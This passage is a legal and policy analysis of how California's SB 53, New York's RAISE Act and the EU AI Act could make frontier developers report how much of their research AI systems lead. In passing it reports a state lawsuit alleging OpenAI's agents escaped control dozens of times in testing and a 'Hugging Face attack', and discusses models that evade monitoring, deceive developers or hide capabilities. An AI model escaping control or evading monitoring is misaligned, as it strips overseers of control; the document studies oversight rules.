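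Section 22757.12(d) requires a developer to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that did no assessment that quarter arguably has nothing to summarise. The framework duty partly closes this gap, because a developer must describe how it assesses the risk and then do what it described. A framework that said "we do not assess internal use" would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But the developer chooses how often to assess and how deeply. It could test whether a model can escape from a secure environment, conclude that the risk is low, and never count how many research tasks the model leads.

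Even if a developer did count them, the argument would still fail, because the act doesn't prescribe what goes into the summary. The legislature listed seven items for the transparency report and four for the incident report, so it could have listed contents for the internal-use risk summary too, but it specified only the subject, the recipient and the schedule. The invented developer could send a page stating that it tested its newest model for attempts to evade monitoring, found none that worked and kept its existing safeguards. That page would summarise its assessment even if the full version included a chapter on the doubling of AI's share from 25 to 50 per cent.

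Some of the act's text supports the argument. Section 5 instructs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. A judge could use these passages to choose the more generous of two plausible meanings, which would help the state if, for example, a company claimed that research agents were not in internal use. But a judge can't use them to require companies to report a percentage that the legislature never mentioned, and the findings explain why the legislature acted but impose no duties.

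The figure matters less under section 22757.12(e), which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The wording doesn't limit the ban to public statements. So if the invented developer told the office that people direct nearly all of its research, while its records showed AI leading half the tasks, the state could argue that the summary was misleading. The ban wouldn't apply if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which might well depend on how the developer defined "direct". A company can also avoid the problem by not discussing AI's role in its research, since the ban doesn't require it to.

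### Promising the figure in a framework

A developer could make reporting the figure compulsory for itself. The act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The hypothetical developer could add a clause to its framework committing it to state, in every quarterly summary, the percentage of research tasks that AI systems led. The clause could also commit it to publish the percentage on its website. If it then failed to report, the Attorney General could sue under section 22757.15 for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

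The clause would need a connection to risk. The act defines a framework as the protocols a developer uses to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, so a percentage that did not serve that purpose might not count as part of the framework, even if it appeared in the same document. The developer could solve this by requiring some action when the percentage reaches a set level. For instance, when AI leads more than half of all research tasks, a senior safety committee might have to approve any further increase in agents' permissions. This would also make the figure more useful, because someone inside the company would have to act on it.

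The good-faith defence would not fully protect the developer, because it applies to the rule on misleading statements and the act has no equivalent defence for the duty to follow a framework. If the developer reported 48 per cent and a later check showed 52, it could argue that the statement was honest. But if it had promised to count every task and had left out a whole research team, the state could treat the omission as a failure to comply, whatever the developer believed at the time.

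The weakness of this route is that a developer can withdraw the promise. When it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval, and the act sets no test for the justification. The invented developer could report 25 per cent in one quarter and 50 in the next, then delete the clause because, in its view, the measure no longer reflected risk. Deleting the clause would not excuse earlier violations, and the justification could not be misleading. Journalists would also notice the deletion, and the embarrassment might deter the company more than the fine. If the company kept the clause but stopped reporting, and a court counted each missed quarter as one violation, the fines for a year would total at most $4 million.

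A company seems to have little reason to accept these terms by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on research automation in posts, where they can change the method whenever they like. A promise in the framework would give the public more reason to trust the figures, but it would expose the company to penalties that competitors without such a promise don't face. Several developers might make the promise together, or a company might offer it to persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary.

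If a developer did make the promise, its staff could help the state enforce it. Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act, and the company may not retaliate. A member of the safety team who knew the promised percentage was wrong would qualify, but an engineer who had only written the software that counts tasks might not. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

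### The allegations against OpenAI in 2026

The first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework came about six weeks after the act took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

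OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had explained in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

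The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint does not appear to have led to any public action under the act, so it remains unclear how a court would interpret an ambiguous framework. A promise about AI's share of research could lead to a similar dispute. The phrase "tasks that AI systems led" is at least as open to argument as "long-range autonomy", and a company could define it in its own favour in a later document. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan he thought the act requires little of a company: "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". If regulators enforce ambiguous promises strictly, the easiest response for a company's lawyers is to write vaguer ones, and a precise percentage is the kind of promise they would remove first.

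In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but mainly under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describe the same two grounds. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so an SB 53 violation could come up in the case. The state may have chosen the older laws because it wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a company breaks the law's reporting rules or its own framework.

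The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, a kind of failure SB 53 was designed to address. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases may not have been reportable under the act. A model's escape that hurts nobody is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. On the default schedule, OpenAI would have owed the state up to three rounds of internal-use risk summaries by the time of the lawsuit, if it had assessments to summarise. Outside OpenAI, only the state would know whether any summaries mentioned a loss of control.

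The state also sought information directly from OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta served with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena could demand a developer's data on research automation if they were relevant to an investigation. However, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. Either way, months of argument with one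 company over a subpoena are a poor substitute for quarterly figures from every large developer.

### What would need a new law

No California agency has express power to add AI's share of research to the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules under section 22757.13(h), but only to designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. A developer could then choose to follow a designated rule, and failing to meet its requirements would violate the California act. If Congress or a federal agency included AI's share of research in such a rule, California could therefore enforce that requirement against developers that chose to follow the rule.

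The office has to create a channel for developers to send their summaries, and it could design a form with a box for the percentage of research done by AI. Some companies might fill it in. But the penalty for an incomplete document applies to documents that the act requires, and the act doesn't require that percentage. California law also generally prevents agencies from enforcing general rules that they have not formally adopted as regulations. The office might claim an implied power to standardise the format of submissions, citing the instruction to read the act liberally, but a new item of content would be much harder to defend as a matter of format. New York's office is in a stronger position because the RAISE Act gives it broad power to make rules.

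Section 22757.14 directs the Department of Technology, which runs the state government's computer systems, to carry out an annual review and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first review is due by 1 January 2027. These definitions determine which companies have to report, not what they report, and "internal use" is not among them. The department can't change the definitions itself and sends its recommendations to the Legislature, so the first review can't lead to a change in the act before the 2027 session.

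Other public bodies can do little to fill the gap. The Office of Emergency Services reports yearly on incidents, and the Attorney General reports yearly on whistleblowers. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, couldn't create its own reporting duty. Governor Newsom signed an executive order in 2026 to speed up the state's oversight of AI, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that it calls for research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control. Such an order can direct state agencies, but it normally can't create a reporting duty for private companies without a statute authorizing it.

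The Legislature seems not to have changed SB 53 in 2026. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. The article's list of their subjects includes data brokers, chatbots, workplace surveillance and AI auditing, but not frontier developers. The auditing laws come closest. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could use these laws to check a percentage that a developer had promised in its framework, but would have no figure to check if the developer had promised none.

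OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the act to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security. These changes would respond directly to the Hugging Face attack and extend the act further into the period before release. They would produce records of misbehaviour but would not show how much research the models do.

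*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, comes closer to the subject. It treats the act as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and the state checking their claims. It lists the full automation of AI research, and the explosion in capabilities that might follow, among the challenges California still has to address. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one official who has thought about the problem, though it still lacks the power to require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

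The smallest amendment that would work would list what the summary in section 22757.12(d) must contain, as the act already does for other documents, and include the AI share of research work. It would also need to require developers to measure that share, since a developer that had never done so could otherwise report that it had no figure. The law could still face constitutional challenges or be overridden by federal law. Companies would also object to the cost. When OpenAI proposed its own amendments, a critic named Kimura told Fortune (2026) that extra staff, technology and committees would slow development and protect established companies from smaller competitors. OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom a year earlier against putting burdens meant for large companies on small ones. That objection is weaker against a duty that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual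 revenue, two of which have already built ways to measure how much of their research AI does.

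## New York's RAISE Act: the power to add reporting requirements by rule

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to work out how much of their research AI does. The March 2026 amendment copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, the ten topics a framework must cover and the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and it doesn't list what a summary must contain either. But the legislature also gave a state office a broad power to write rules, which no California agency has, and that power might extend to new reporting duties.

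### How New York came to adopt California's text

The legislature passed its own version of the act in June 2025. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to use California's wording for most of the law but keep some New York provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists the amendment's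 two numbers, A9449 and S8828, as the same bill.

The 2025 version came closer to covering research automation than the 2026 text that replaced it, because it included a test that the 2026 text lacks. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a developer would have had to test, before release, whether anyone could use its model to develop another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of "critical harm", the earlier term for a catastrophe. This would have made companies study how far their models could help build new ones, but it would not have produced a percentage, because a model may be capable of research that nobody gives it.

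The act also lost its audit requirement. Cooley attributes the change to the 2026 amendment, while MultiState dates it to an earlier round of edits. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the 2026 amendment in the Senate, tried to restore outside checks with a second New York State Senate bill titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year to assess whether the developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also compare the company's statements about catastrophic risk with its own findings. If a rule or a framework promise ever produced a figure for AI's share of research, the verifier would be well placed to check it.

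### The office, its disclosure statements and its fees

DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, has somewhat more control over the internal-use summaries than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's act has no such provision for summaries. If a New York summary included AI's share of research, the Attorney General, the state's main enforcer, could see it.

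Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which California does not require. Under section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement names the developer, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

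Developers fund the office through "pro rata" assessments, but the act does not specify how to divide the cost. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each, while shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies. Under either method, developers would pay for any specialists the office hired to check research data.

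The office could try adding a line for AI's share of research to the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Davis Polk, a law firm, concludes that the department can ask for more than the listed items. If the line were added, a developer whose share went from 25 to 50 per cent would have to file again without waiting two years, because a material change triggers a new filing.

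The disclosure statement is probably the wrong place for the figure, though. Everything on the statutory list helps the state identify and contact a company, so a court might read "all the information" as covering only information of that kind. The act's confidentiality provisions cover incident reports and internal-use assessments but not disclosure statements, so a company would have to rely on the trade secret exemption in the state's general freedom-of-information law to keep the figure private. The penalty for a missing or false statement is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, although the office can impose it after a hearing without suing.

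### The wording of the rulemaking clause

The most important clause is section 1429, the last in the new article. It begins with an ordinary power to adopt rules that implement the act "as needed". It then says DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to the extent it determines that this "will facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose of this article". The clause gives three examples, after the words "including but not limited to": information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

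The office must connect a requirement to safety as well as transparency, and a court could ask whether the evidence supports that connection. The required finding is still fairly easy to make, because the office does not have to show that the requirement would prevent a catastrophe or that its benefits exceed its costs.

It is harder to say what "consider" means. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the clause as a power to "impose" additional requirements. A developer could reply that the legislature would have granted that power explicitly, as it did elsewhere in the act by saying that the office "may adopt regulations" recognising federal standards on incident reporting. On this reading, the office could study new requirements but not impose them. It could recommend them to the legislature in its annual report, which must include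 any updates to the act that the office recommends.

The broader reading, that the agency can adopt new requirements and not just consider them, is more persuasive. Any agency can consider new requirements without permission, so a clause that allowed only that would have no effect. The clause also appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority", directly after the power to adopt rules, and it calls for a formal determination, which would be odd if nothing binding could follow. Still, no court has interpreted the clause, and a company facing an unwelcome rule would argue for the narrower reading.

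### What supports a rule on AI's share

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens with ten findings. They repeat California's call for mandatory, standardised and objective disclosure, and state that public trust would benefit from information about frontier AI capabilities because companies study the effects of their technology internally. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on research automation are neither mandatory nor standardised, so a rule with a common definition would fit that purpose well.

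The office would also build on the existing duties on internal use. A rule could require each summary to state how much research the developer's models do and how much of that work people review. An official who read that no model had evaded monitoring that quarter would want to know whether the models had led 50 research tasks or 2,000.

The second number, on human review, would help justify the first. The percentage alone would be weak evidence for the safety finding that section 1429 requires, because it would not show how closely anyone checked the work.

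The Department of Financial Services has long written detailed rules. Its cybersecurity regulation has applied to financial companies since 2017, and the department expanded its requirements on governance, risk assessment and incident response in late 2023, according to SaltyCloud's *Conducting a NYDFS NYCRR 500 (23 NYCRR Part 500) Risk Assessment*. In May 2026 the department also issued guidance on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) shows how the guidance links its advice to existing sections of the regulation, such as those on secure software development and suppliers. The office could likewise start with guidance suggesting that developers include AI's share of research in their summaries. Developers could ignore the suggestion, but the office would learn which of them could produce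 the number.

This experience has limited relevance to AI developers because the cybersecurity rules bind companies that the department licenses or supervises under banking, insurance and financial services law. An AI developer is not one of those companies merely because it trains a large model, so the office's authority over it comes almost entirely from the RAISE Act.

### The limits New York courts put on agencies

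New York's constitution gives lawmaking to the legislature, and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has struck down agency rules that made policy the legislature had not. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The state's Public Health Council had banned smoking in many indoor public places after lawmakers repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. The Council relied on a very general power to protect public health. The court ruled against it and gave four reasons:

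- the Council had weighed health against economic and social interests, with exemptions for bars and waivers for hardship that had nothing to do with health
- it had written a whole set of rules on a clean slate, without legislative guidance
- the legislature had tried many times to settle the question and failed
- the rules did not draw on any special expertise

Courts weigh these considerations together rather than treating them as a checklist. In 2014 the Court of Appeals used them to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on servings of sugary drinks. It has upheld many rules since then and in 2018 upheld the city's flu vaccine requirement for children in day care.

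A rule about AI's share of research would start in a much better position on the "clean slate" point than the smoking ban did, because section 1429 expressly mentions additional reporting. A developer would answer that the clause's examples all concern documents or events the act already covers, and that a measure of how a company organises its research is a different kind of information. The words "including but not limited to" weaken this argument but don't defeat it, since the new information must still serve the act's purpose of managing catastrophic risk.

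The legislature's past choices are less clear evidence. A developer could argue that the office can't bring the subject back because lawmakers dropped the 2025 test of whether a model could help build another one. But that test was one part of a text that the amendment replaced entirely, and dropping a duty to test models before release is different from refusing to let a regulator ask how companies use their models. A single negotiation also looks very different from the years of failed smoking bills in *Boreali*. Gounardes's bill helps the developer slightly more, because it suggests that at least one supporter of the act thinks outside verification needs a statute. But a yearly inspection by an accredited firm is a much heavier burden than an extra line in a summary.

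Whether the office weighed interests improperly would depend on how it wrote the rule. If it exempted companies because the figure might hurt their share price, or set the definition to protect local employers, it would be making the sort of choices that the court objected to in 1987. Protecting trade secrets would be safer, since the act already does so. The office might have trouble showing expertise because it is new and sits inside a financial regulator, but the department could cite its work on cybersecurity and has begun to hire for the RAISE Act.

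Two other decisions suggest which reporting rules courts might uphold. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the Court of Appeals considered health department rules on executive pay at organisations that received state money. It upheld limits on how the organisations spent that money but struck down a limit that applied even when the pay came from other sources. By analogy, a requirement to include a figure on research by frontier models in the internal-use summary would be easier to defend than one to report a company-wide measure of productivity that includes every coding assistant. In 2017 a mid-level appeals court upheld a New York City rule that made chain restaurants put a warning symbol beside very salty dishes. The rule informed customers without restricting what restaurants could serve, and a reporting rule would likewise leave developers free to automate as much as they liked.

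A narrow rule would probably survive a challenge based on agency authority, but a broad one might not. Even if the agency has the authority, federal law might override the rule, or the rule might compel speech unconstitutionally.

### Research done outside New York

The act covers a frontier model only if a company develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. This clearly includes a model that a company sells to New Yorkers, but it may not include an unreleased model that researchers use only in San Francisco, which could be the model doing most of the research.

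AI now leads 2,000 of the invented developer's 4,000 research tasks, and the company's own models lead 1,400 of those. Suppose an unreleased model that runs only in California leads 900 of the 1,400. The developer could argue that New York may ask only about the other 500, or 12.5 per cent of all its research tasks. The company could truthfully report 50 per cent, 35 per cent or 12.5 per cent, depending on which models counted.

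The state has a good counterargument when any part of the work happens in New York. If a few researchers in a Manhattan office use the model, it is arguably operating partly in the state, and the act would cover the model itself, not only those researchers' sessions. But a company could deny the Manhattan office access to the model. A better rule would require the figure by model, with the location of use, so that the state office could see what the territorial limit excluded.

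### The bargain with California

Developers would also object that the governor promised them one set of rules. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Governor Hochul's office, quotes her describing the act as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". If New York required developers to report the percentage of their research done by AI and California didn't, the two states' rules would differ, and companies might have to build a measurement system for a single state.

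The bargain, however, included section 1429, and Cooley warned developers at the time that the rulemaking power could lead to further differences. In the governor's announcement, Bores said the law "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". Both sides could cite this statement, which mentions more disclosure but suggests that some of it would come from the legislature. The governor's promise is more a political obstacle than a legal one, because the office belongs to her administration and is unlikely to adopt a rule she opposes.

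### Steps and minimum periods

Davis Polk notes that the office's rules must go through notice and comment. The State Administrative Procedure Act sets out the general procedure. The office would first draft the rule and a regulatory impact statement covering the rule's legal authority, need, costs, paperwork and alternatives. It would also have to analyse the effects on small businesses, rural areas and jobs, or explain why there were none. That analysis should be short because the RAISE Act has a $500 million revenue threshold.

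The office would then publish a notice in the State Register, the state's weekly bulletin of agency action, and wait at least 60 days for comments. If it changed the text substantially in response, it would publish a revised proposal and wait at least another 45 days. When it adopts the rule, it must publish an assessment of the comments, and the rule normally takes effect when the notice of adoption appears in the Register. The table shows a fast timetable for a rule proposed on 3 February 2027, assuming the office needs a few weeks to deal with each round of comments.

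| Step | Minimum wait | Without a revision | With one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal appears in the State Register | None | 3 February 2027 | 3 February 2027 |
| First comment period ends | 60 days | 4 April | 4 April |
| Revised proposal appears | None | Not needed | 12 May |
| Second comment period ends | 45 days | Not needed | 26 June |
| Notice of adoption appears | None | 21 April | 14 July |
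| First full quarter under the rule ends | Not applicable | 30 September | 31 December |
| First figures reach the office | 30 days after the quarter under current guidance | 30 October 2027 | 30 January 2028 |

The department's record suggests a slower pace. It took about a year to make the last major change to its cybersecurity regulation, proposing it in November 2022, revising the proposal on 28 June 2023 and finishing in late 2023. In its comments on the revised text, the Chamber (2023), a business group that still had concerns, called the department's 92-page assessment of the earlier comments impressive. A rule on AI's share of research would attract at least as much argument about definitions, and a thorough answer to the comments would help the office defend the rule in court. Companies generally have four months to sue after a rule takes effect.

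An emergency rule could take effect on filing, but it lasts only 90 days unless the agency renews it, and the agency must explain why the public can't wait. The New York Department of Financial Services used one to stop automatic increases in check-cashing fees while it worked out a new method for setting them. In that case, a delay would have cost customers money. The office would find it harder to argue that it urgently needed a quarterly statistic, unless an incident had just shown that a company had lost track of what its research agents were doing.

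### The office in December 2026

DIGIT is still very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September. He is deputy director for the RAISE Act, and more staff were due to join him in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. Infobae reports that the new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks. The centre could perhaps also advise on how to measure research automation.

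Registration is open, and the state can act against large developers that miss the 1 January deadline, but a spokeswoman would not say how. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law. If a rule required every quarterly summary to include the share of research done by AI, and a court treated each omission as a separate violation, a developer that refused for a year could face penalties of up to $10 million ($1 million for the first omission and $3 million for each of the other three), compared with $4 million for a broken framework promise in California.

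The office does not appear to have proposed a rule that would add to what developers must report. National Law Review describes the portal and the quarterly deadlines in detail and mentions department guidance, but no proposed regulation. This may be partly because the rulemaking power takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January, and the amendment lacks the sentence, common in New York bills, that lets an agency finish its rules before a law starts. The office could arguably have proposed a rule in 2026, but adopting one then would have invited a legal challenge.

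Hochul's position has shifted since she insisted on California's text. In September she said she would explore ways to build on the act, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that she had raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". If the first reporting period is January to March 2027, the first internal-use summaries will be due on 30 April, and the current guidance lets developers omit AI's share of their research from them.

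## The EU Code of Practice: Model Reports and the AI Office's power to ask

New York's office would have to adopt a rule, and perhaps defend it in court, before it could make developers report AI's share of their research. The European Commission can already question developers through its AI Office and fine them for misleading answers. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also describe, in the Model Report on each of their most capable models, how they have used that model to develop others. But neither the Code nor the AI Act requires developers to report what percentage of their research is done by AI.

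### Systemic risk and its sources

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition has no threshold like the state laws' 50 deaths or $1 billion, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because no single incident would be that large.

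The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies that build on a model and sell the results. A developer could argue that an agent used only by its own researchers has no such chain. The Commission could reply that a flaw introduced by a research agent may reach every customer of the next model. Recital 110, an introductory paragraph that guides the act's interpretation, helps the Commission because it mentions the risk of models "training other models".

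Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. Relying on a model for research is one such use and a plausible source of risk. But the article doesn't list what an assessment must contain, and a company can assess this source of risk without measuring how much of its research the model does.

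### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use a new model for research long before customers can buy it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their best public ones on average. The chapter sets out the arguments on whether the act covers a model during that period. The dispute concerns only unreleased models, because once a company has put a model on the EU market, Article 55 covers its use inside the company too.

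The case against coverage starts with Article 2(1)(a). The act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, while placing a system or model on the market normally means offering it to others. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If this reading is right, a developer could run its research on an unreleased model for a year without any duties under Article 55.

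Pistillo gives two arguments for the opposite conclusion. One reads "placing on the market" broadly. The act's definition covers supplying a model for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and the Commission's guide to product law describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. Giving a model to a company's own researchers would arguably meet this definition. But Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of the phrase, and the broad reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

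Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. Under recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A research agent is such a system, because a model can't edit code or start a training run until the developer connects it to tools and computers and gives it permissions. Without this reading, he adds, the act could cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model and miss one built on the most capable general model.

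The European Commission counts some internal use of a general-purpose AI model as placing it on the market. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include use for internal processes among the examples. Its *General FAQ* narrows this to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 likewise exempts "purely internal processes" that do neither.

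So for research agents, the question is whether research is essential for providing a product. A developer could say that its product is the model it sells today, which would keep running if every research agent stopped. The Commission could answer that developers sell a succession of models, and a company whose agents lead half of its research can't produce the next one on time without them. AI's share of research would be good evidence of this, so a company with a high share has a reason not to calculate it.

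A developer might also claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a model that also writes product code has more than one purpose, and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. To separate the two, he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, while research on using the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

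Pistillo admits the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is very large-scale science, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied work as scientific research. A discovery from a scientific project can also become the basis of the next product. Even so, the exemption probably wouldn't cover most automated research at a large developer, because the company uses the same models for many other things.

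Location also matters, as it does under New York's law. The AI Act covers AI systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU, but Article 55 covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market. If the invented developer's unreleased model runs only in California and nobody in the EU uses it, the AI Office would struggle to apply Article 55 before release. If researchers in a Dublin office use the model, both of Pistillo's routes are available.

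### What the Code says about research automation

For companies that sign it, the Code goes further than the act on internal use. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". A signatory's framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, must take into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". However, a Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. If a developer successfully argues that internal use does not count as placing a model on the market, its unreleased research model needs no report.

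The chapter touches on research automation in several places, and AI's share of research fits some of them better than others.

| Provision | Relevant wording | Would AI's share of research fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 11 | "capabilities to automate AI research and development" | Neither required nor a natural fit, since the point concerns what a model can do |
| Appendix 1.4, point 2 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Permitted, as evidence |
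| Measure 1.1, point 2(c) | "estimates of timelines" for reaching the next level of risk | Permitted, and required if the estimate assumes a particular share |
| Measure 7.1, point 2 | "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" | Description required, number permitted |
| Measure 7.3, point 4 | "the use of other AI models and/or AI systems" over the next six months | Description required, number permitted |
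| Measure 7.5 | "material changes in the systemic risk landscape" | Arguably required after a large change |
| Measure 10.2 | "a summarised version" for the public | Permitted, but the developer may leave it out |

The first item is one of 14 capabilities that signatories treat as possible sources of systemic risk. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's risks, so the AI Office may well learn how a model performs on tests of research skill. Those results don't show how much research the model does. A company might let a model lead 10 per cent of its research tasks when it could lead 80 per cent, or it might hand most of its work to a model that isn't very good. The share of research done by AI is closer to another source of risk on the list, the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".

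Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess for every model the chapter covers, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the definition, it may emerge from "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", which is a clearer link to research automation than anything in the state laws. The chapter also lists risks from "concentration of power" for consideration, which matches the worry that a few people could run a largely automated company.

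A signatory must write scenarios for how people might lose control of AI, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can give the estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". A company might well cite the share of its research that AI leads when it explains the estimate, but the Code doesn't require this.

### Forecasts in the framework

Each signatory to the Code must sort the main systemic risks into measurable tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

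Research automation could greatly change these dates. Suppose the invented developer needs 12 months of progress at last year's pace to reach the next tier. If automation doubles the pace, it will get there in six months. A company that gave the six-month estimate in its framework would have to state the assumed doubling, but it would have to state AI's share of the research only if it had derived the doubling from that share. METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company can estimate a speed-up without knowing the share.

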